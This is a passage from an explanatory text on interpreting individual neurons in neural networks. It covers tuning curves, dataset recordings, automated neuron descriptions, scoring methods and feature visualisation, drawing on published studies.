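for every angle θ, with one coloured curve for each of the three conditions. Each coloured curve is a slice with the condition held fixed. The activations range from −1 to 1, and a negative value puts the point on the opposite side of the centre. For instance, an activation of −0.5 at 30° appears in the same place as 0.5 at 210°. Dashed lines mark the negative values so that readers can tell them apart.

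In a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, 35 had activations that kept one sign at every angle for two of the conditions and changed sign for the third. Suppose that a neuron is always positive for hand movements and for combined movements, but is negative at some angles for eye movements. A negative activation then proves that only the eye moved, while a positive one could occur in any of the three conditions. This inference requires comparing all three coloured curves.

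### Different images with the same activation

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activation changes along a path through the space of images. The level set for an activation c is the set of all images I with a(I) = c, much as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. For the neuron |x₁ − x₂|, the level set for 0.5 consists of two parallel lines, x₁ = x₂ + 0.5 and x₁ = x₂ − 0.5. With d independent inputs, a level set usually has d − 1 dimensions, so level sets of images have too many dimensions to draw in full.

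Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, used an image generator that takes 4,096 numbers as input. For cells in the visual cortex of monkeys, they searched for a picture that produced a strong response, then varied the generator's input in two directions around it and drew contours on a heat map of the responses. One cell responded strongly to a reddish-pink round object. The contour at 80% of its maximum response formed a loop, and the objects pictured along it had about the same shape but varied in hue. The cell also responded well to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. It therefore seems to tolerate changes of colour, which a tuning curve would have revealed only if the experimenters had chosen to vary colour. Many other contours joined pictures whose common property was hard to put into words.

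Wang and Ponce then ran 792,000 searches on 360 neurons in an image network. For each neuron, they found one image that excited it strongly, then searched for other images that produced a chosen level of activation. Some searches started from the exciting image and others from random points. In every layer, searches from random points ended further from the exciting image, on average, than searches that started at that image and tried to move as far from it as possible. In a middle layer, they ended about 1.5 times as far away.

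They concluded that most of the neurons have several separate peaks, so a tuning curve drawn through one peak would miss the others. This conclusion depends on a search being able to reach every part of a connected level set. If some searches got stuck, two regions that look separate might be connected.

### Artificial or natural stimuli

Neuroscientists have long disagreed over whether to study vision with simple artificial stimuli or natural images. The main argument for artificial stimuli is that they give researchers more control. Cammarata and colleagues point out that their photographs contained almost every imaginable curve, but the curves weren't labelled by orientation or radius. Properties also occur together in photographs. Many of the images that most excited one of their neurons, 3b:379, showed clocks, so photographs alone might suggest that it detects clocks, but a drawn arc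 excites it without a dial or hands. Wang and Ponce add that collections of natural images sample the space of images too irregularly for drawing contours.

However, a neuron's response to simple shapes may not predict its response to a cluttered scene. Entezari and Bair (2019) give the example of cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual system. An earlier study had found that some of these cells responded most to shapes with moderately blurred edges, but it had used only simple shapes, so nobody knew how the cells would respond to blur in a broad range of natural images. The curve study raises a similar concern, because a drawing that activates a neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average is off-distribution in at least one respect.

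Artificial stimuli do not always have such extreme effects. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested a model of the mouse visual cortex with 88 sequences of moving gratings and other patterns. They report that the activity was similar to that produced by the natural videos used in training. Comparing the two kinds of activity is worthwhile in any tuning experiment, although similar overall activity doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to the same features.

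A reviewer of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* noted that studies with synthetic images and studies with natural images had both found that cells in V2 and V4 are sensitive to the borders of objects, including curved ones.

In studies of living animals, the dispute over drawn shapes and photographs is partly about time. Entezari and Bair explain that researchers can show only a limited number of images while recording from single cells in an awake primate, so every drawn shape takes the place of a photograph. An artificial network has no such limit, so there is little reason to use only one kind of stimulus. Drawn shapes are better for measuring how a known property affects a neuron, and photographs are better for finding which properties to measure.

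A member of Cammarata's team sorted more than 800 real images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. The labels largely matched the activations, and nearly all strong activations came from curves. But strong activations were rare, and most images labelled as curves produced weak activations or none. When the team weighted each activation level by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

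The group attributes much of the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, it made pictures of what the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and many of these showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. But the pictures come from the same network, and from a layer that already contains curve neurons, so they are weaker evidence than a second person's labels would be.

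### What a tuning curve cannot show

Testing a neuron only with drawings of curves can show which curves it responds to, but not whether it also responds to other things. Suppose one neuron computes a(I) for an image I, and another computes a(I) + g(I), where g(I) is zero for every drawing in the test. For example, g could be a response to printed words. The two neurons have exactly the same tuning curve. Adding drawings at finer steps between the curves would not distinguish them unless g were nonzero for some of the new drawings.

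The label "selective for orientation" can be wrong if the stimuli vary only in orientation. Suppose a neuron responds to dark pixels in the lower left corner. An arc rotated about the centre of the image passes through that corner only at some angles, so the tuning curve has a clear peak. Shifting the arc sideways would move or remove the peak.

A flat tuning curve also describes a neuron's response only to the stimuli tested. In the early layers of their mouse model, Bertram and colleagues found neurons that were strongly active throughout but showed no selectivity for any of the patterns or directions tested. These neurons might still distinguish between other kinds of images.

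Unit 406 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, the layer after 3b, shows how drawn stimuli can mislead researchers. On drawn curves it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues looked at the photographs that activated it and found the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They concluded that the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledged that choosing between such descriptions is partly a matter of judgement.

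## Responses recorded on real text and images

Photographs led to a corrected description of unit 406 because they contained cups and pans that nobody had thought to draw. Many studies use only existing texts or images. The researcher runs the network on a collection of them, records a neuron's activation on each one and looks for a pattern.

### How often each activation occurs

The simplest plot of such a recording shows how often each activation occurs. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* describes two ways to draw it. A histogram divides the range of activations into bins and counts the inputs in each bin. A jittered density plot draws one dot per input and scatters the dots sideways at random so they do not hide one another. Common activations appear as dense bands.

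For the thermometer neuron, a histogram with ten equal bins from 0 to 0.1 would have about a tenth of the days in each bin and none outside that range. If the first thermometer jammed on one day in a thousand, a few days would appear far to the right of the others. Their bars would be too short to see without a logarithmic vertical axis.

A density plot has no axis for the input. It can show that a neuron is active on only a few inputs, or that its activations fall into two groups, but finding what the inputs in a group have in common requires looking at the inputs themselves.

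### The inputs that excite a neuron most

Researchers usually start with the top-activating examples, the inputs in the dataset that give the neuron its highest activations. If the top 20 photographs all show aeroplanes, a natural first guess is that the neuron responds to aeroplanes.

Network Dissection is a way to measure, rather than guess, which objects a neuron in an image network responds to. As Feucht and Bau explain in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), it marks the parts of each image where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%. A second network marks where each object on a list appears, so the method can only find concepts on that list. Each object's score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both marks cover divided by the area at least one covers. If the neuron's region has 40 pixels, the aeroplane has 50 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. In the later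 layers of a network that classified scenes, the method found neurons that consistently responded to aeroplanes, heads or fur.

Sparse probing instead starts with a concept and looks for neurons that respond to it. The researcher labels texts, for example as German or not German, and trains a small classifier that takes the activations of only one neuron, or a handful, as input. If a classifier with one neuron succeeds, that neuron's activation separates the two kinds of text. Feucht and Bau describe a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues that found single neurons for properties such as "is Python code" in the middle layers of language models. In early layers, the study also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, in this case assorted short word sequences.

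Any neuron has 20 examples that activate it most, even if its activation hardly varies. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring that a neuron's high activations may be close to its average and that the neuron may have no well-defined function. A density plot of the neuron's activations quickly shows whether the top examples stand apart from the rest.

### Why words are hard to sweep

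Recordings are especially common in research on language models, because text is hard to vary in a controlled way. A researcher can change a temperature or the angle of a grating in small steps, but words have no natural order to step through. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, which a researcher could vary smoothly. However, most of the lists in between would match no token, so they would be off-distribution inputs.

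Words also change one another's meaning. The nearest equivalent of a slice is to change one word in a sentence and keep the rest fixed. An invented neuron responds to "bank" when it means a riverside. The table gives its activation on the last word of two sentences as the second word changes.

| Second word | "The … walked to the bank" | "The … walked to the office" |
|---|---|---|
| fisherman | 4 | 0 |
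| child | 1 | 0 |
| cashier | 0 | 0 |

The unchanged words are the values held fixed. Replacing "fisherman" with "cashier" lowers the activation by 4 in the first sentence but has no effect in the second, so the replaced word interacts with the rest of the sentence. A bar chart suits these results better than a line chart because the substituted words have no natural order.

In a model that reads from left to right, the substituted word must come at or before the word where the researcher records the activation, because later words cannot affect that activation. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing the parts of a language model, includes this rule in its instructions for writing neuron descriptions.

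The first sentence has six words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 300,000 ways to replace one word and 37.5 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results, such as "The of walked to the bank", are not sentences that anyone would write. A collection of real text avoids such combinations, but it also determines which contexts the researcher sees.

### One neuron, several datasets

The choice of dataset can change what a neuron appears to do. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that uses the words on both sides of each position. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The researchers concluded that the neurons encoded something far more complex than the top sentences from any one dataset suggested.

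The texts that most activate a neuron can differ between collections. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3m + 2l, where m measures how much a text is about music and l measures how legal its language is, both from 0 to 1. In an encyclopaedia of the arts, l is always close to 0, so the top examples are about music. In a collection of contracts, m is close to 0, so the top examples are the most legalistic. Both lists are accurate and look consistent. In a collection that included a court judgment about a song, with m = 0.8 and l = 1, the judgment would rank first, with an activation of 4.4.

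The dataset therefore affects a list of top examples in the same way that the fixed values affect a slice. In the encyclopaedia, l hardly varies, so the examples don't show how it affects the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, which cover only narrow ranges of possible English sentences. They found the same effect for weighted combinations of neurons. BERT is small and old by current standards, but the point about datasets does not depend on the model's size. A practical precaution is to repeat the recording on text from several sources and compare the lists.

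### How much the highest activations matter

Even within one dataset, the inputs that excite a neuron most may be a poor guide to how it responds to the rest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on a network's predictions comes from these top inputs.

They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection. They set one neuron at a time to zero on every image and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss. (In a convolutional network they counted a whole channel, with its copies at every position, as one neuron.) The neuron's impact on an image is:

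I = (ΔAcc − ΔLoss) / 2

For each image, ΔAcc starts as 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. This value is then divided by the number of images that the full network classifies correctly. ΔLoss is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. The researchers then ranked the images by activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting with the highest activation, so that helpful and harmful effects both counted.

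| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of total impact, all layers | Share of total impact, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% | 0.319% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% | 2.007% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.22% | 13.59% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.42% | 39.38% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.46% | 84.55% |

An image in the top 100 has on average about 7.6 times the impact of a typical image, but the other 49,900 images account for more than 98% of the total impact. MILAN, an earlier method that generates descriptions of neurons in image models, uses only the top 15 images.

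The size of this result depends partly on using zero as the replacement value. If a neuron's activation is about 0.4 on nearly every image, setting it to zero disturbs the network on all of them, including those where its activation is typical. Replacing the activation with its average would assign less impact to these images and more to those with extreme activations.

Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal intervals and plotted which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 136 in the last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, so a list of its top examples would show only those. At lower activations, most of its images showed dog-like animals. Neuron 140 was more consistent, with birds at every level, though the kinds of bird differed. The highest intervals contain far fewer images than the lowest, so the class proportions in them are less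 certain.

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog. To test a description, they used a separate model to estimate the probability that each concept was present in each of 10,000 new images, then correlated the weighted sum of those probabilities with the neuron's real activations. For neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of three earlier methods, and 0.12 for Network Dissection.

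A correlation of 0.38 means that the description accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation. Part of the advantage may come from using related models to write and test the descriptions. With a test model from a different family, the correlation fell to 0.30, but it was still the highest of the methods compared. Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the remaining difficulty arises because many neurons have no simple description.

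### Gated neurons

In many recent language models, a neuron's highest activation is not even the right place to look for some of its behaviour. These models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, the gate signal g and the input signal i, and multiplies them after applying a smooth function to the first. In the common SwiGLU design, the activation is:

a = Swish(g) × i, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

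Swish resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Swish(2) is about 1.76 and Swish(−2) is about −0.24. The table shows the activation for each combination of signs.

| | i = −3 | i = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | −5.28 | 5.28 |
| g = −2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |

With the gate signal at −2, raising i from −3 to 3 lowers the activation, whereas with the gate signal at 2 the same change raises it. The drop is smaller than the rise because Swish never falls below about −0.28. The activation is positive when both signals are positive or both are negative, and negative when their signs differ.

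In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a tool that separates these cases. They ran OLMo-7B, a language model with published training data, on 45,734 texts containing just over 20 million tokens. For each neuron, they recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred, along with its average and its 16 most extreme examples.

Gerstner and Schütze's main example is a neuron in the model's last layer whose output weights promote the word "again". Its gate and input weights are very similar, and both point away from "again". From the weights alone, the researchers expected the gate and input signals usually to have the same sign, which would make most activations positive. But in 67.7% of the recorded cases, the gate signal was positive and the input signal negative, which gives a negative activation. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb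 such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

The link with "again" appeared when both signals were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The strongest examples included the word "once", where "once again" would be a natural continuation. In these cases the model already ranks "again" highly. The product of the two negative signals is positive, and the neuron makes "again" even more likely.

These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12. A list of its largest positive and negative activations would therefore have left out the cases that best explain the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern for the two sign combinations with a positive input signal, which together make up the remaining 15% of cases.

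### Descriptions written by language models

A large model has far too many neurons for people to read the examples for each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used one language model, GPT-4, to describe the neurons of a smaller one, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability* (2024):

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and select the 20 that excite the neuron most.
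2. Give GPT-4 examples from these texts, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new text without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For example, a neuron described as "medical jobs" might have real activations of 0, 5, 0, 0, 6 and 0 on the six words of "The nurse said the doctor left", while the activations predicted from the description are 0, 8, 0, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is 0.99 even though the predictions are too high, because correlation ignores scale. If the neuron also had an activation of 5 on "left", which the description does not cover, the correlation would drop to 0.75.

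The team released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its description using the neuron's activations improved the scores.

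*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons with high-scoring descriptions were active on all the texts that fitted those descriptions, and only on those. It found high error rates even for the descriptions that had seemed most reliable. Interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

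### What the scores measure

The choice of test text can make a score too generous. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. This mixture makes the test practical, but descriptions that are too broad can still score well on it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct description. The table gives three scores for four possible descriptions, including recall, the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision, the share of fitting images that activate the neuron.

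| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the description "animal" is too broad but has the same recall as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same precision as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" above the other three. A common test asks people whether a neuron's top examples fit its description, which measures only recall.

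Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on 18 scoring methods. In the first, they randomly removed about half of a good description's positive labels and checked whether the score fell. In the second, they added random positive labels until there were about twice as many. Only five methods passed both checks: ordinary correlation, IoU, the F1-score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

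Correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs failed the second check, which adds incorrect labels. The version tested used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Suppose the correct concept appears in 0.2% of all inputs and the extra labels cover another 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has an extra label is only about 5%, so the score usually stays the same even though half of the labels are now wrong. A description can therefore score highly on such a mixture even if it fits many inputs to which the neuron does not respond.

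Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing both checks is a minimum requirement. They also tested the methods on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for correlation on the mixture.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Methods from 2026 allow for neurons that respond to more than one thing. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for broad descriptions of a neuron's top examples, split those descriptions into single conditions and grouped similar conditions. They then revised one description per group up to five times, each time choosing the best-scoring of eight candidates.

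In three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the method produced an average of 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The average correlation between simulated and real activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, of which the revisions contributed about 0.05 to 0.10.

These scores are much higher than the 0.147 from 2023, but they measure something different. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each selected layer, while the earlier study covered every neuron. Liu and colleagues also aimed each description at one group of texts that strongly activated the neuron, so the scores do not measure how well the descriptions predict the neuron's activation on ordinary text.

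The grouping can also lose information. In one example, the first descriptions of neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final descriptions cover comment symbols, plus signs and faulty or unfinished code, but none mentions calculation.

A neuron with a high automated interpretability score can still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, reports scores for three neurons in a small Gemma model. The highest-scoring neuron, at 0.93, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, which scored 0.64, responds to web styling code and conversational writing.

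In other tests, a language model matches descriptions with evidence instead of predicting activations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses two. In one, the model is given the evidence about a neuron and must pick the right description out of ten. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In the other, the model is given one description and ten text excerpts, and must pick the five that activated the neuron. Random guessing would get half of them right on average, and all five right once in 252 attempts.

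Such tests are easy to score, but the result depends on the alternatives. The description "animals" would identify a neuron for dogs if the other five excerpts were about tax law, but not if they were about cats. All ten excerpts also come from strong activations, so the test cannot show what the neuron does at lower levels.

### Combining recordings with controlled changes

Unlike a sweep over chosen values, a recording shows how often a neuron is active in use. But, as with curve neuron 3b:379 and its clocks, properties that occur together in the data are hard to separate. If neuron 8893 is active on "#" at the start of a comment in Python code, the cause could be the symbol, its place at the start of a line, or the surrounding code. A researcher can test these possibilities by replacing "#" with another symbol, moving it to the middle of the line, or putting it in an ordinary sentence,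 and recording the activation each time.

Some methods for image networks automate this step. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* creates new images from a proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds as the description predicts. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent built on a multimodal version of GPT-4. It can retrieve a neuron's top images, generate new ones, edit them and use the results to choose its next experiment. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools.

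Generated images can create the opposite bias to top-activating examples. Suppose a neuron responds to all cats and its proposed description is "black cat". Every generated picture of a black cat will activate the neuron, so the description will appear correct. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the images do not come with labels for every other place where the concept occurs. Testing the description on ordinary photographs would show that the neuron also responds to ginger cats.

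Recordings can miss rare inputs. If a phrase occurs on average once in 100 million tokens, there is about an 82% chance that a sample of 20 million, the size that Gerstner and Schütze used, does not contain it. A neuron that responds only to that phrase would then appear inactive. Someone who already suspected the phrase could type it in and see the activation, but they could not discover the phrase from the recording.

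## Inputs optimised to excite a neuron

Recordings can contain only inputs that someone has collected, but a computer can build a new one for a chosen neuron by gradually changing an input so that the neuron's activation rises. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named this method activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Researchers working on image networks usually call it feature visualisation, because the result is a picture.

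Suppose the search for an input that excites neuron C in the bicycle network can use any temperature from 10 to 40 °C and any rainfall and wind speed of zero or more. It ends at 25 °C on a dry, calm day, where C's activation is 4. The search varies every input, so nobody has to choose values to hold fixed. But it returns only one point of the response function, whereas a slice gives a whole curve.

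### The objective and the search

Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as:

x* = arg max a(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here "arg max" means the input x that gives the highest activation while the network's parameters, θ, stay fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs, and it must equal a set value, ρ. Some limit of this kind is necessary because a search on neuron C could otherwise lower the rainfall below zero, and at −100 cm the activation would be 104.

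For a first-layer neuron, the best input of a given norm is proportional to the neuron's weights. With weights of 3 and 4, a bias of −5 and a norm of 2, it is (1.2, 1.6), for which the activation is 5. Deeper neurons have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels, each between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would change as each pixel changed.
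3. Change every pixel in proportion to its gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Maximising a ReLU neuron's value before the activation function, rather than its output, avoids a practical problem. The output has a gradient of zero wherever the neuron is inactive, so a gradient-based search that began there would never move.

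The table shows the search on the two-input neuron, starting from the input (2, 0). The neuron's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, and each step adds 0.2 times the gradient to the input, then rescales the result to a norm of 2.

| Steps taken | x | y | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 4.60 |
| Limit | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5 |

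When a neuron's activation has several peaks, the optimised input can depend on where the search starts. For the thermometer neuron, |x₁ − x₂|, a search with the norm held at √2 ends at (1, −1) if x₁ starts above x₂ and at (−1, 1) if it starts below. The activation is 2 at both points. Both are off-distribution, but they correctly show that the neuron responds to disagreement between x₁ and x₂.

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron, in networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. They suggested that these neurons might have just one main peak. Wang and Ponce ran searches in a later image network and found evidence of several separate peaks for most neurons, so a single run cannot rule out other peaks.

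### Keeping the image natural

Fixing the norm limits the overall size of the pixel values but not their arrangement. Erhan and colleagues got worse results for digits when they kept every pixel between 0 and 1, so they allowed values that no real image in the dataset could have. In networks trained on photographs, an image optimised without further constraints tends to look like noise.

Many small effects added together are enough to produce such noise. Suppose a neuron takes 150,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 15 to the neuron's total, but a person would hardly see the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, exploit the same effect. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that adversarial examples and feature visualisation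 both push up a neuron's activation and differ mainly in the starting image, which is a real picture for an adversarial example and often random noise for feature visualisation.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images and maximise:

a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, R could add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 3, while 1, 1, 0, 0 has a penalty of 1. Suppose a neuron has activations of 10 and 8 on these patterns. The alternating pattern scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 2, the scores are 4 and 6, so the smoother pattern scores higher.

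Another remedy, jittering, shifts the image slightly before each step, so a fine pattern that excites the neuron only in one exact position scores badly. Rotating or rescaling the image works similarly. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable pictures. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used an image generator, a second network that had learned to produce realistic pictures, and its results looked almost real.

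These constraints make the pictures easier to interpret, but they also partly determine what the pictures show. In the four-pixel example, changing λ changed the picture even though the neuron stayed the same. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, raise this concern about the method in general. If a generator can draw dogs well but not abstract textures, a dog-like picture may reflect the generator as much as the neuron. Repeating the search with a different constraint would show which parts of the picture persist.

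### A peak without the curve

Even a perfect search leaves most of the response function unknown. Let x run from 0 to 1, and compare two neurons:

P(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Q(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both neurons have their maximum of 1 at x = 1 and their minimum of 0 at x = 0, but they differ everywhere in between. At x = 0.5, one is nearly inactive and the other is nearly at its peak. Activation maximisation finds x = 1 for both and minimisation finds x = 0 for both, so neither method distinguishes them, but a line plot of activation against x would.

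In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what someone could predict about a neuron's activation on a new input, given only the inputs that minimise and maximise it and the activations at those two inputs. Guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, and no rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Their proof uses two functions that share the same minimising and maximising inputs. Halfway between those inputs, one function is still at its minimum and the other has already reached its maximum.

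P and Q illustrate that knowing the response only ever rises doesn't help. Prediction can fail even for a weighted sum of two inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. Both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have their minimum at (0, 0) and maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues could guarantee correct predictions only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one input.

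The result also depends on the constraint used in the search. If the norm of the input vector were fixed and its individual values were free, the best vector for each weighted sum would be proportional to the weights and would show which value counted more. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

Their theorems concern what optimised images can guarantee. They show that nearly any neuron could have a counterpart with the same extremes but very different behaviour, not that training tends to produce such pairs. Experiments are needed to determine whether optimised images help explain neurons in real networks.

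### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could use optimised images to predict activations. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. They then chose which of two new photographs also excited the channel strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time. One photograph came from those with the highest activations and the other from those with the lowest.

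The reference images were either photographs or images optimised with a widely used method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. In the main experiment, ten participants saw both strongly and weakly activating references. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

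A further experiment with 23 participants tested four ways of presenting the images. Photographs outperformed optimised images in all four, and experts did no better than lay people. Choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference, which is evidence against the suspicion that published pictures work only because researchers pick the best ones.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because researchers mainly want to know how a neuron behaves on natural images. That is fair for this use, but the experiment does not measure how well people could predict responses to drawings or other unusual inputs. It also used only extreme activations, so its accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what people could achieve on ordinary pairs of photographs.

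Supporters of optimised images also claim that they should contain only what drives a neuron's activation, whereas photographs show a dog's eyes along with the rest of its face. If this is true, optimised images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph will change the activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this prediction. They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part. In one copy, the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers recruited 323 people online, including those in supporting experiments, and assigned 50 to each of five sets of reference images. Two of the researchers also took the test.

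The table compares the results for the two tasks. The margins of error for the online participants in the covering task were 3 to 5 percentage points.

| Task and references | Optimised images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between photographs, main experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Same task and presentation, further experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Same task, one strongly activating reference | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
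| Choose between covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the covering task, participants did better with optimised images than with no images, but no better than with photographs. Their accuracy was about the same with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

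Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time, without any reference images. People shown the optimised images did about 4 points better than this rule. They did better when the two squares had very different effects, and accuracy varied widely between channels. A square of fixed size may also cover the important part only roughly, which would make any kind of reference image look less useful.

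The experiments show that optimised images carry some information about real neurons, so the worst cases in the theorems do not fully describe real networks. However, the experiments do not support the claim that these images reveal the causes of an activation better than photographs do.

### Following the images through the network

The results may be disappointing because optimised images and photographs strongly activate a neuron through different computations in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer because each one corresponds to a known class, such as cats, and made an optimised image for each class.

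They then fed the optimised images and ordinary photographs through the network and compared the activations in every layer. Their measure was a rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are among the most active for both images. They rescaled it as follows:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

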